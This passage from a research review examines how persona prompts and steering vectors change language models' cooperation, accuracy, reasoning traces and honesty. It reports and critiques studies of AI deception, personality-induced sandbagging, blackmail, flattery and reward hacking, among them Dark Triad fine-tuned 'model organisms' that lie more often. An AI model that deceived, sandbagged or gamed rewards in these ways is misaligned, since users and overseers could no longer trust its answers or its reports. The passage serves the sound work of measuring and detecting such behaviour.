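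Kumar and colleagues then compared the direction separating the two copies' activations with 515 published persona vectors for the same model. The direction ran from roles such as caregiver and altruist at one end to saboteur, spy and hacker at the other. The absolute cosine similarities were 0.31 to 0.41, whereas the best match for a random direction was usually below 0.05. One possible explanation is that training gave the model a worse character, which then made it less generous.

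The steering test didn't support that. Steering the models along the combined persona direction changed transfers by at most $0.09, although the two copies' transfers differed by $1.66. In tests on the original model, steering at other layers and along other persona directions never changed transfers by more than $0.24.

This null result is compatible with the $40 rise in giving that Sun and Zhang found, because the two studies used different models, games and steering strengths. Kumar and colleagues steered by one or two times the difference that training had produced, while Sun and Zhang added up to three times the full difference between altruistic and selfish answers. A strong altruism vector can evidently change how much a model gives. But a vector can also correlate closely with a change in behaviour without causing it, so subtracting a "saboteur" vector from a model that has become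 selfish may not reverse the change.

The same training had a large effect on promise-keeping. In a fishing simulation, five agents shared a lake whose stock doubled each month, up to 100 tons, and they could talk between catches. Groups made up only of the original model kept the fishery going for the full twelve months. Replacing one member with the exploitative-user copy ended the fishery early in all 15 runs, even though the other four agents were unmodified. The copy caught more than it had promised in 82% of the months that followed a promise.

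### The story around the task

Researchers can present the same payoffs as a story about prisoners, fishing quotas or two shops fixing their prices, and a model may respond to the story more than to its persona. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) compared the two influences. According to the summary in *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026), the story explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did. The persona effects that carried over from one story to another came from descriptions whose words correspond to actions.

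The ratio depends on how different the chosen stories and personas are, so it won't always be "several times". The comparison still gives good reason to distrust a persona effect measured in a single story. Ong and colleagues, for instance, used only variants of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one set of payoffs, which they list as a limitation.

Bai and colleagues found something similar about action words when they simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discussed 20 published spinal cases. They replayed the same medical evidence in every run and changed only the prompts of the agents acting as chair and deputy chair. When the prompts set out rules of conduct, an autocratic chair decided to operate immediately in 93% of runs and an avoidant chair in 2%, compared with 57% for a chair with no persona.

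Prompts that described only the chair's character, without the rules, kept 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant effect. The autocratic chair still made hasty decisions, and the avoidant chair still delayed and asked for extra tests. But the autocratic chair no longer ignored warning signs, and the avoidant chair no longer passed the decision to the family.

Character descriptions can therefore change a model's decisions without naming the behaviour, but naming it makes the effect larger and broader. The adjective method uses "cooperative" as one of its markers for agreeableness, which complicates any claim that agreeableness makes models cooperate. An experimenter would have to rerun the games without that word to find out what the rest of the trait does.

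## Checking whether reasoning and accuracy change

A persona can make a model get questions with right answers wrong, such as exam questions, tax calculations and drug doses. It can also change the model's reasoning without changing its answers. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a persona might lengthen this reasoning trace, remove the checking or end it early. The trace may not be what produced the answer. A tester therefore has to find out separately how many answers are right, how the model reasons towards them, and whether the written reasoning affects the answers.

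### Expert personas and right answers

People often tell a model that it is an expert in the hope of getting better answers. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found 21 papers that used personas to improve performance, 15 of which tested only OpenAI models. Some had no run without a persona to compare against. The researchers then tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks, with more than 21,000 questions whose answers a program could check. They measured three things:

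- **Expertise advantage** is accuracy with a persona expert in the task's subject, minus accuracy with no persona. It should be zero or higher.
- **Robustness** is accuracy with the worst of a set of irrelevant personas, minus accuracy with no persona. These personas specify only a name or a favourite colour, so the result should be zero.
- **Fidelity** is the rank correlation between the accuracy of several personas and the order one would expect from their education or expertise. It should be positive.

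Expert personas raised accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. In many of those tasks, accuracy did not change significantly. The best case was Llama 3.1 70B with personas such as "expert in ancient history", which improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. Gemma 2 27B with narrower personas, such as an expert in Minoan civilization, got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

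Irrelevant persona details often lowered scores in every model, by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. Taking the worst of twelve names or six colours exaggerates the problem, since one of a dozen personas will usually score below the baseline by luck. A 30-point drop is too large to be luck on tasks with at least 200 questions each, but answer formatting might explain some of it. The researchers extracted answers by matching text patterns, which could miss a correct answer if the persona changed how the model laid out its reply. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried prompts meant to prevent these effects, but the prompts worked only for the largest models.

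Giving a persona more education or expertise closer to the task sometimes raised accuracy, but the effects were often inconsistent or negligible. A persona's stated qualifications are therefore a poor predictor of the model's accuracy.

### More depth, less clarity

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question with no role, with a one-line expert role, and with a more detailed role prompt from a set of 38. In one version, a text-similarity search picked the detailed prompt, and in another, a second model picked it from the search's best matches. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

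| Prompt | Expertise depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.69 |
| One-line expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.63 |
| Role picked by search | 3.90 | 4.51 | 3.99 | 4.78 |
| Role picked by search and model | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.81 |

The average score over all six criteria was 4.39 with no role and 4.38 with the best-chosen role, because the gain in depth nearly offset the loss in clarity. Roles slightly raised scores on requests for advice (from 4.38 to 4.40) and lowered them on requests for an explanation (from 4.44 to 4.32). A cardiologist's caution may help someone asking whether chest pain is worrying, but a person who asks how interest rates affect inflation probably just wants a plain explanation.

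Xiao and colleagues wrote the fuller role prompts to encourage professional terminology, so some of the lost clarity may come from the model following that instruction. The one-line prompt reduced clarity about half as much. One model assigned the accuracy scores without an answer key, and a difference of 0.05 in such scores is too small to show that roles make answers less correct.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, used newer models and real requests. They searched public chat logs for requests that gave a chatbot a role and a task, then wrote two versions of each that differed only in the role. They gave both versions the same one to three extra instructions that software could check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Eight models answered, and a simulated user continued each conversation for up to five turns. For five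 of the eight models, the table shows the percentage of prompts for which the model followed every extra instruction, and a depth score from 1 to 5.

| Model | Instructions followed, no persona | With persona | Expert depth, no persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5 | 55.6 | 3.24 | 4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 58.3 | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4 | 60.1 | 3.28 | 3.80 |
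| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9 | 58.0 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0 | 58.9 | 1.99 | 2.04 |

Personas reduced instruction-following by 17 to 30 points in all eight models. This is the most convincing result in the study, because a biased judge model can't have caused it. In one case, the user asked for a regular expression (a text-search pattern) and banned commas from the response. Without a persona, the model gave only the pattern. With an "analyst" persona, it added an explanation that used four commas while noting that the pattern had none, as instructed. Compliance fell most for rules that apply throughout an answer, such as word limits and forbidden words, and less for rules about titles and section labels.

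The persona adds depth to most models' answers, but part of the gain comes from length. For Qwen, the persona's advantage in depth was 0.97 points overall and 0.46 among pairs of answers of similar length. Broken instructions could account for more of the gain, since an answer that ignores an eight-sentence limit has room for extra detail. Comparing depth only where both answers followed the instructions would show how much. The drop in instruction-following stayed almost the same after adjusting for length, so length didn't explain it.

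These results don't show whether personas made the content more accurate. Ji and colleagues had four judge models score the same 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model. Two judges rated the persona answers slightly more correct, and two rated them slightly less correct. All four rated the persona answers as deeper. Three human annotators agreed with the main judge about as often as they agreed with each other.

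Some of the extra detail has no support in the conversation. In the largest Qwen model, 7.3% of persona answers contained such unsupported specifics, mostly statistics and the names of people or institutions. Across six models, a judge comparing answers in pairs preferred the persona version on this criterion 22% to 36% of the time. The researchers didn't look the claims up, so some of them may be true. The average difference disappeared after adjusting for length, which suggests that personas add unsupported claims mainly by making the model write more.

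### Whether a careless persona has lost ability

Expert personas are meant to improve a model's performance, but a careless persona should worsen it if the model acts it out. Fitz and colleagues used the adjective method at its most extreme levels and placed the description before each question in several benchmarks. They report that the careless (low-conscientiousness) description lowered the safety test scores of GPT-4.1 and two Llama models by 20 to 40 points, and that MMLU scores also dropped substantially.

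They then varied the wording and tone of the conscientiousness prompts and averaged the results. The figures are percentages.

| Test | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 86.2 | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.9 | 66.5 |
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgements) | 69.2 | 54.9 |
| WMDP (hazardous chemistry knowledge) | 73.6 | 68.2 |
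| Changing an answer when challenged | 29.3 | 76.1 |

The size of the effect on general knowledge is uncertain. The table gives a gap of 4.0 points on MMLU, but the paper's worked example of an effect size uses scores of 84.6% and 70.0%, a gap of 14.6 points. The persona lowers the score in both cases, but only the larger drop would make the model much less useful.

The wording of the low-conscientiousness prompt explains the largest gap in the table. The prompt begins with "extremely unsure", so it makes sense that the model abandoned its answers when someone disputed them.

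A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps its knowledge and its score should recover once the prompt is removed. The important question is whether the model can use that knowledge while it plays the persona. Fitz and colleagues raise the possibility of personality-induced sandbagging, in which the persona makes the model score below its ability.

Another of their results supports this. When they combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high neuroticism, GPT-4.1's score on everyday moral judgements fell by 26.4 points and Llama 3 70B's by 22.0, but both lost less than 3 points on MMLU. If describing a model as careless made its knowledge inaccessible, adding words like "dishonest" and "anxious" shouldn't bring it back. The model is more likely acting out whatever the description makes most prominent, which is incompetence when the prompt specifies only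 low conscientiousness and malice when it combines all three traits.

Several tests could distinguish lost ability from acted carelessness:

- **Ask for wrong answers.** Keep the persona and tell the model to pick a wrong option on four-option questions. A model that couldn't use its knowledge would still hit the right option about 25% of the time, while one that could use it would almost always avoid it. A score near zero would settle the matter. A score near 25% might mean only that the model was careless about this instruction too.
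- **Limit the persona to style.** Add a line to the prompt explaining that the character is careless in manner but always gets the facts right. If accuracy recovers, the model could use the knowledge all along.
- **Check which questions it misses.** Reduced ability should mostly affect questions that the model already found difficult. An acted persona may also miss easy ones that the model otherwise gets right every time.

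The same tests are useful for personality vectors, but a vector is more likely than a prompt to cause a real loss of ability, because steering disturbs the computation that produces the answer. Handa and colleagues measured a 45-point drop in Gemma 2 2B with an agreeableness vector, which looks much more like lost ability than role-play.

WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Fitz and colleagues count the lower scores under a careless persona as a loss of safety, but a lower score on this test would normally indicate a safer model. If the persona only hides the knowledge rather than removing it, the lower score shows neither a loss nor a gain in safety. An evaluator who tested a model under such a persona would underestimate what it could tell someone who used a different prompt.

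High-extraversion prompts had a narrower effect, lowering TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3, with little change in MMLU. Fitz and colleagues describe this as reduced honesty, but TruthfulQA only records whether the model chose the true answer, so the lower scores could reflect mistakes rather than lies.

### Characters inside a reasoning trace

Answer scores don't show what a persona does to the working. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, tried to observe this in the activations while a model reasoned. They started from the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld's account of problem solving, which divides it into episodes such as reading, planning and checking, and defined a character for each of eight episodes:

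| Character | What it does |
|---|---|
| Interpreter | restates the problem |
| Analyst | identifies its structure and constraints |
| Planner | sets out an approach |
| Solver | carries out the calculations |
| Explorer | tries alternative ideas |
| Verifier | checks results |
| Monitor | tracks progress and notices confusion |
| Arbiter | commits to a final answer |

Herrmann and colleagues built a vector for each character with the pipeline of Chen and colleagues, using opposing prompts such as an instruction to respond like a strategic planner and an instruction not to plan. They then projected the model's activations onto each vector at every token it wrote. This gives eight curves along the trace, which they call a polylogue. They warn against taking the term to mean that the model contains eight speakers.

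Averaged over many multiple-choice questions, the curves look sensible. The interpreter is most active at the start, the explorer and solver in the middle, and the arbiter at the end. It is less clear that the curves match what the model is writing at a given moment. To check, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B label each paragraph with one character, then ranked the eight characters by their activity in that paragraph. A paragraph scored 1 if the labelled character ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

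A fixed ranking of the characters by how common their labels were, using no activations, scored 0.49 to 0.59. The vectors did slightly better than this on two models (0.51 against 0.50, and 0.54 against 0.49) and worse on the other two. On Qwen2.5 14B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, the vectors scored 0.35, barely above the 0.34 expected from random rankings. One label per paragraph is a crude standard, since a paragraph can include both calculation and checking, but that doesn't explain why the vectors did so much worse than the fixed ranking on Qwen.

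The eight vectors also overlap. They span only about two to four independent directions, depending on the model, and the solver and verifier vectors have an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in absolute value. A change along the verifier vector is therefore largely a change along the solver vector too, so it is hard to say that the model was "checking" at a particular point.

Herrmann and colleagues next used the curves to predict whether the final answer would be right, and were correct for 61% to 81% of answers, depending on the model. Predictions using eight random directions were about as accurate. The activations therefore contain information about whether the model will answer correctly, but the characters' meanings add little.

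In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, a reasoning model (one trained to write long traces), the strongest predictor was activity along the monitor vector at the last token, which was associated with wrong answers. The researchers think this is because good reasoning has settled on an answer by then. The pattern might also come from their limit of 3,072 tokens per sequence, since a trace that reached the limit would stop partway through its reasoning and probably be marked wrong. Two other results fit this explanation. The last token was especially predictive in all three reasoning models but not in the ordinary model, which writes shorter answers, and none of the reasoning models scored higher than the ordinary one without steering.

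For the steering experiment, the researchers used each model's five strongest predictors to decide which vectors to add or subtract, and in which paragraphs. For example, if planner activity in a late paragraph was associated with right answers, they added the planner vector there. They subtracted a character's vector where its activity was associated with wrong answers. Each model answered 504 new questions with and without steering.

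| Model | Accuracy without steering (%) | With steering (%) | Difference in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.3 | 64.1 | about 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 62.3 | 64.5 | about 11 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano 8B | 44.4 | 48.8 | about 22 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0 | 38.5 | about −73 |

The three gains are small and the paper doesn't test their significance, but the loss is too large to be due to chance. The researchers chose the layer and steering strength using a different set of characters, so the settings may have been badly wrong for Phi. They also didn't repeat the schedule with random vectors, so even the 22 extra answers in Nemotron can't be attributed to characters such as the planner.

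The experiment shows even less about how steering changed the reasoning itself. In one published example, adding the arbiter vector in the fourth paragraph made DeepSeek's model commit to a solution and stop. But the researchers didn't count how often steering shortened a trace or measure whether it made the model plan more or check less. Stopping early could help a model that tends to run out of tokens and harm one that would have caught its mistake had it continued. The researchers warn that suppressing the monitor could be dangerous where self-checking matters.

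### Whether the trace explains the answer

A persona may change the style of a reasoning trace without affecting how the model reaches its answer. In the comma example, the model's note about following the rule itself contained a comma, which shows how unreliable a model's account of its own work can be. In the previous section's games, steering also changed the model's justifications for its gifts more consistently than it changed the gifts.

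When the explorer vector is active but the text contains no exploring, the model may be doing something it doesn't write down, or the vector may respond to something other than exploring. The polylogue can't show which. Herrmann and colleagues allow for both explanations, and the results with random directions make the second at least as likely as the first.

A more direct test is to swap reasoning traces. The tester picks a question that the model answers correctly without the persona and incorrectly with it, and saves both traces up to just before the answer. The model with the persona then continues from the trace that led to the correct answer, and the model without the persona continues from the other. If the answers follow the traces, the persona caused the error through the written reasoning. If the model with the persona still answers incorrectly, at least part of the persona's effect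 bypasses the written reasoning. The tester needs a model that can continue a partly written response, and should repeat the swap on many questions because a single answer can change by chance.

Even if a reasoning trace determines the answer, it may not include the reason for that answer, such as a preference that comes with the persona. Inserting a mistake into the trace can show that the model uses what it has written, but it can't reveal an influence missing from the trace.

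### A paired-run procedure

The studies above suggest a procedure that someone could apply to a persona before putting it into use:

1. **Choose questions with known answers** from the work that the model will do, and attach a few instructions that software can check. Without these, the tester would miss the loss that Ji and colleagues found in every model.
2. **Run every question under four prompts:** no persona, the persona, a neutral prompt of the same length, and an irrelevant persona such as a name. Keep everything else the same, including the model version and the space allowed for the answer.
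3. **Repeat each run,** perhaps ten times, and try several wordings of the persona. In the tests by Fitz and colleagues, the standard deviation of MMLU scores was 2.4 points under careless prompts and 0.6 under conscientious ones, so a single run of a careless persona could be quite misleading.
4. **Score the answers** as right, wrong or unusable. Counting unusable answers separately prevents a formatting problem from looking like a loss of knowledge. Record which wrong answer the model chose too, since its errors may follow a stereotype of the persona.
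5. **Score the traces separately,** for length, mistakes, and whether the model checked its result. The scorer shouldn't know which prompt produced a trace or whether the final answer was right, and people should score a sample as well.
6. **Compare question by question.** An unchanged average can hide many answers that went from right to wrong and as many that went the other way.

Even a neutral prompt changes scores, but it is easy to leave out of the comparison. When Fitz and colleagues told Llama 4 that it was neither agreeable nor disagreeable, its TruthfulQA score rose by 9.2 points.

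Suppose a tester takes the model's most common answer to each of 500 questions, with and without the persona. The persona turns 45 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, a net loss of 25 answers, or 5 percentage points. If the persona made no difference, the 65 changed answers would split about evenly, and the gap between the two groups would have a standard deviation of √65, or about 8. A gap of 25 is about three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

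Suppose the neutral prompt turns 35 right answers wrong and 28 wrong answers right, a net loss of 7. The persona's content then accounts for about 18 of the 25 lost answers, and any prompt of that length would probably have caused the other 7. The tester should use the same test to compare the persona and neutral prompts directly before attributing the difference to the trait.

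## Checking whether the model becomes more deceptive

A model with a persona may give a wrong answer by mistake or despite having the right answer available. Users can guard against mistakes by checking the model's work, but a deceptive model may also misreport what it did.

### What counts as deception

In tests, a model counts as deceptive when it gives someone a false or misleading message and has information showing that the message is false. Definitions of human deception usually also require that the deceiver intends to create a false belief and benefits from it. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) leaves out intention because language models have no mental states to examine, and judges deception by patterns of behaviour, much as biologists do with animals.

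A false statement is deceptive only if the model has the correct information. A model that names the wrong capital city because it never learned the right one has made a mistake. A tester can check whether the model has the information by asking the same question in a separate conversation without the persona, or can supply the fact in the prompt. Even then, a single false statement is weak evidence of deception. Hagendorff looks for a systematic pattern and classes hallucinations as errors.

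A model playing a role can say false things without misleading anyone. If a history student asks a model to play Aristotle and it writes that the Sun orbits the Earth, the student knows the model is giving Aristotle's view. But a customer can't see a system prompt that tells an assistant to play a pushy salesman, so a false claim that only one item is left in stock could deceive them.

An agent can exploit people without lying. For example, it can demand a ruinous price from a desperate buyer, or report a colleague's real mistake to win a promotion.

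Silence and broken promises are harder to classify. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) count an agent as deceptive if it neither shares information that others need nor uses it to help them. Many narrower definitions require a false statement. The honesty rates of the MBTI agents described earlier don't clearly measure deception under either definition, because an agent that broke its word may have changed its plan after announcing it.

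A model can also deceive without a dark persona, to prevent misuse. Researchers at Anthropic compared lie-detection methods in five settings. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly when the prompt implied that the user meant to misuse the answers. A villainous persona prompt might suggest misuse too, so wrong answers under such a prompt could come from safety training rather than the character.

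### A Machiavellian prompt in 2023

Hagendorff ran his experiments in July 2023 on GPT-4 and the ChatGPT of the time. In one task, the model is in a house with another person, and only the model knows which room contains an expensive object and which contains a cheap one. The other person asks where the expensive object is. In a second task, the model decides which of two boxes to label as containing the expensive object.

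In a scenario about stopping a burglar, GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room in 98% of cases and labelled the wrong box in 100%. This shows that the model could deceive in a situation where most people would approve, but not how readily it deceives without a reason.

To test that, Hagendorff removed the burglar and the motive. He then compared responses to the task alone and after a prompt designed to evoke Machiavellianism without directly mentioning deception. The figures are the percentages of deceptive choices across 240 versions of each task.

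| Model and task | Plain task | After Machiavellian prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pointing to a room | 0.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4, labelling a box | 22.9 | 90.8 |
| ChatGPT, pointing to a room | 9.2 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, labelling a box | 35.8 | 49.2 |

With two options, random answers would be "deceptive" half the time. ChatGPT's rates after the Machiavellian prompt are close to that, so the prompt may have confused it about which object was where. GPT-4's 90.8% rate is too high for confusion to explain. Hagendorff attributes the deception in the plain tasks to slight misalignment, but confusion might explain some of it, since the model gains nothing from mislabelling a box in those tasks.

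Besides describing a trait, the prompt also had the model write a passage about pursuing its own interests before it began the task, so its own scheming text was in its context when it chose a room. Hagendorff notes that earlier text strongly influences what a model writes next. He also had to bypass both models' safety training to get the passage, so the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary persona prompt would do.

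### Steering Dark Triad features

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) made a model more exploitative, aggressive and callous by steering it with vectors, but found no increase in deception.

They steered Llama 3.3 70B with sparse autoencoder features. To find the features, they had the model respond to 140 items from Dark Triad questionnaires, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and selected the three features that best separated the two sets of responses. The labels of these features concern manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences. For comparison, Berg and Lulla also picked three features by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic".

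In the main test, the model rated twelve short scenarios from 1 to 5, with higher scores for darker choices. Three scenarios concerned exploitation, three callousness, two deception, two aggression and two grandiosity. The model also took a 27-item Dark Triad questionnaire and considered 20 moral dilemmas. The harm achieved little in half of the dilemmas and prevented something worse in the rest. Berg and Lulla ran each condition five times.

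| Condition | Scenarios (1–5) | Questionnaire (1–5) | Accepts harm for little benefit (%) | Accepts harm for a large benefit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20 | 20 |
| Weaker steering | 1.60 | 2.72 | 18 | 40 |
| Stronger steering | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48 | 50 |
| Steering in the opposite direction | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40 | 36 |
| Features found by label | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46 | 56 |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40 | 50 |

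Under stronger steering, the ratings for reporting a colleague's error to get ahead and for claiming credit for a team's work both rose from 2 to 4. The rating for retaliating against a public insult rose from 2.0 to 3.4. On an empathy questionnaire, callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while the model's rating of its ability to read other people's emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. People high in the Dark Triad traits show a similar combination of callousness and ability to read emotions.

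The two deception items were letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer. Both scored 1.00 with and without steering. Berg and Lulla also used a sender-receiver game, in which the model sees what two options pay and tells another player which to choose. For example, option A might pay the sender $5 and the receiver $10, while option B pays the reverse. The honest message is that A is better for the receiver, but the sender could earn more by lying and saying B is. The model's answers to six such scenarios were the same in every condition.

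Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate pathways in the model. They suggest that safety training has targeted lying in particular and done less to curb other antisocial tendencies.

### Whether deception really stayed the same

The study's effect sizes make its results look more decisive than they are. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. For the scenarios, stronger steering had a d of 10.6. But the standard deviation here reflects differences between five runs of the same questions on the same model, rather than differences between people, and those differences were tiny (0.05 without steering and 0.09 with it). A d of 10.6 therefore shows that the result is repeatable. The rise was 0.77 points on a scale that spans four, and the steered model's average was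 still below the midpoint.

The same design could easily miss a small rise in deception. Suppose steering raised the underlying probability of answering "2" instead of "1" on the deception items from almost nothing to 10%. The study sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours the likelier answer, so the model would still answer "1" all ten times (two items, five runs each) in about 88% of such experiments. The items that rose most had all started at 2, although one feature by itself did raise the rating for ignoring bullying from 1 to 2.

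The result also depends on which items count as deception. Claiming credit for a team's work normally gives people a false impression, but Berg and Lulla count it as grandiosity. They count it as exploitation to let a profitable misunderstanding continue, and that rating rose from 2.0 to 3.6. In one of the moral dilemmas, steering also made the model accept hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Some kinds of deception clearly increased if the definition includes misleading by omission.

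With the Machiavellian prompt, the average over twelve items was 4.83, which is a total of 58 out of a possible 60. Both deception items must have risen to at least 3, because the total could not have exceeded 56 if either had stayed at 1. The persona prompt therefore raised two ratings that steering did not, so safety training evidently hadn't fixed them in place.

Yet the results of the sender-receiver game didn't change even under this prompt, which suggests that the game can't detect deception in this model. Berg and Lulla's own validation supports this, because the model still recommended option B after they swapped the two options' payoffs. The model's message doesn't depend on what is true or who profits, so whether the message counts as a lie depends only on which option the experimenter called B. When they let the model explain itself, it claimed that its choice paid it more even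 when both options paid it the same.

A better version of the test would reverse the payoffs in half of the rounds and include rounds in which lying gains the model nothing. The tester would conclude that the model had become more deceptive only if it sent false messages more often in rounds where lying benefited it.

Other results raise doubts about the steering itself. Steering away from the dark features doubled the model's acceptance of nearly pointless harm, from 20% to 40%. This suggests that almost any disturbance might affect the model's answers to the dilemmas, and the study has no random-direction control to rule that out. On the scenarios, the three features together produced a rise of 0.77, less than the 0.85 sum of their separate rises (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32). Berg and Lulla nevertheless describe the features as acting synergistically, with a combined effect larger than that sum.

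The scenarios are also closer to self-report than to behaviour, because the system prompt told the model it was taking a personality questionnaire and had to answer each item with a single digit. Steering changed how the model rated self-serving acts, but the study doesn't show whether the steered model would lie more or less often when talking to someone.

### Training the Dark Triad into the weights

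Fine-tuning appears to increase lying. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained variants of seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same Llama 3.3 70B, only on extreme answers to Dark Triad questionnaires. The smallest training set had 36 items. A "model organism" is a model that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study the misbehaviour.

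The variants then played a sender-receiver game with six rounds. In three rounds, lying would benefit the model and harm the other player. In the other three, telling the truth would help the other player with little or no loss to the model. The table gives averages across the seven models.

| Variant | Lies told (of 3) | Helpful truths told (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 1.03 | 2.41 |
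| Machiavellian | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| All three traits | 1.44 | 2.31 |
| Psychopathic | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| Narcissistic | 1.62 | 1.81 |

Lulla and colleagues stress that the training answers contained no instruction to deceive, so the models must have generalized from describing themselves as dark to acting that way. The narcissistic variants lied the most, and the researchers say this matches their survey of 318 people, in which lying in the game helped predict narcissism. The match is weak, because their statistical model for narcissism had an R² of −0.09 on people it hadn't been fitted to, slightly worse than guessing that everyone is average.

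Damage to the models could also explain much of the change. A model that answered at random would tell, on average, 1.5 lies and 1.5 helpful truths. Every dark variant moved towards 1.5 on both measures, although the narcissistic variants went slightly past 1.5 on lies. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the variants follow instructions poorly because they overfitted to the short answers used in training.

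Random answering can't explain all the changes. In moral dilemmas where harm achieves a greater good, the original models accepted the harm 49.6% of the time and the variants trained on all three traits accepted it 71.9% of the time, which is further from chance. For the lies, the best control is a set of variants the researchers trained on the same items with the opposite answers. If damage from training caused the extra lies, these kinder variants should also lie more than the original models.

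### Emotion vectors, blackmail and cheating

Vectors that don't represent dark traits can also affect misconduct. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had access to the model's activations because they work at Anthropic, which developed it.

For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text, because these had nothing to do with emotion.

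The resulting vectors are active even when a prompt describes a situation that would evoke the emotion without naming it, such as an eviction notice after 18 months of unemployment. In a message about taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed how active they were.

Steering with the vectors also changed the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and rated each activity using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

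Their main finding is that emotion vectors also causally affect how often the model commits blackmail, flatters users and engages in reward hacking, which means passing a task's test without properly doing the task. Chen and colleagues' evil vector targets malice directly, but an operator using an emotion vector to make an assistant more excitable could change its conduct without intending to.

Only some of this misconduct is deception. Blackmail, for example, can rely entirely on true information. Reward hacking is deceptive when the model presents the result as a proper solution, and flattery is deceptive when the model praises work despite having information that shows it is bad. Testing whether an emotion vector makes a model less honest therefore requires examining what the model told people as well as what it did.

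Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say they don't imply that the model feels anything. They also found no sign of a persistent emotional state in the model's activations. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, including the emotions of other characters.

### Spontaneous and instructed deception

A Machiavellian prompt comes close to telling a model to deceive, but a deployed assistant that misleads a customer has usually had no such instruction. Luikham (2026) compared the two cases in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, giving Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that contained a fact and a question about it. Some scenarios told the model to be honest or deceptive. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and a second model judged whether it did. The study covered fabrication (inventing something false)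 and omission (leaving out something relevant).

Luikham computed separate vectors for spontaneous and instructed deception. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission when measured while the model was writing its answers, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Spontaneous and instructed deception therefore share much, but far from all, of their representation.

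He also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect deceptive answers. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception, while those trained on instructed deception were 89% accurate on spontaneous deception. The gap was much larger when the probes also had to classify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed deception correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, though they correctly identified 99.5% of honest answers. A lie detector trained on a model that was instructed to deceive could therefore miss many of the lies that the same model tells unprompted.

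For steering, the advantage was reversed. Luikham took scenarios in which the model had spontaneously fabricated something and steered it away from deception. The instructed vector made 97% of the answers honest, and the spontaneous vector made 86% honest. These percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, so the difference could be due to chance. Random vectors made 35% of the answers honest. Some of these would probably have been honest without steering, since Luikham selected scenarios where the model had fabricated once, and it might not do so again.

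Current models differ greatly in how much they deceive spontaneously, even without a persona. Casey and colleagues measured this with a game set in Minecraft, in which four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food. An agent alone in one of these rooms gets 2 points, and agents who share one get less. An agent who chooses the fourth room, the "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information.

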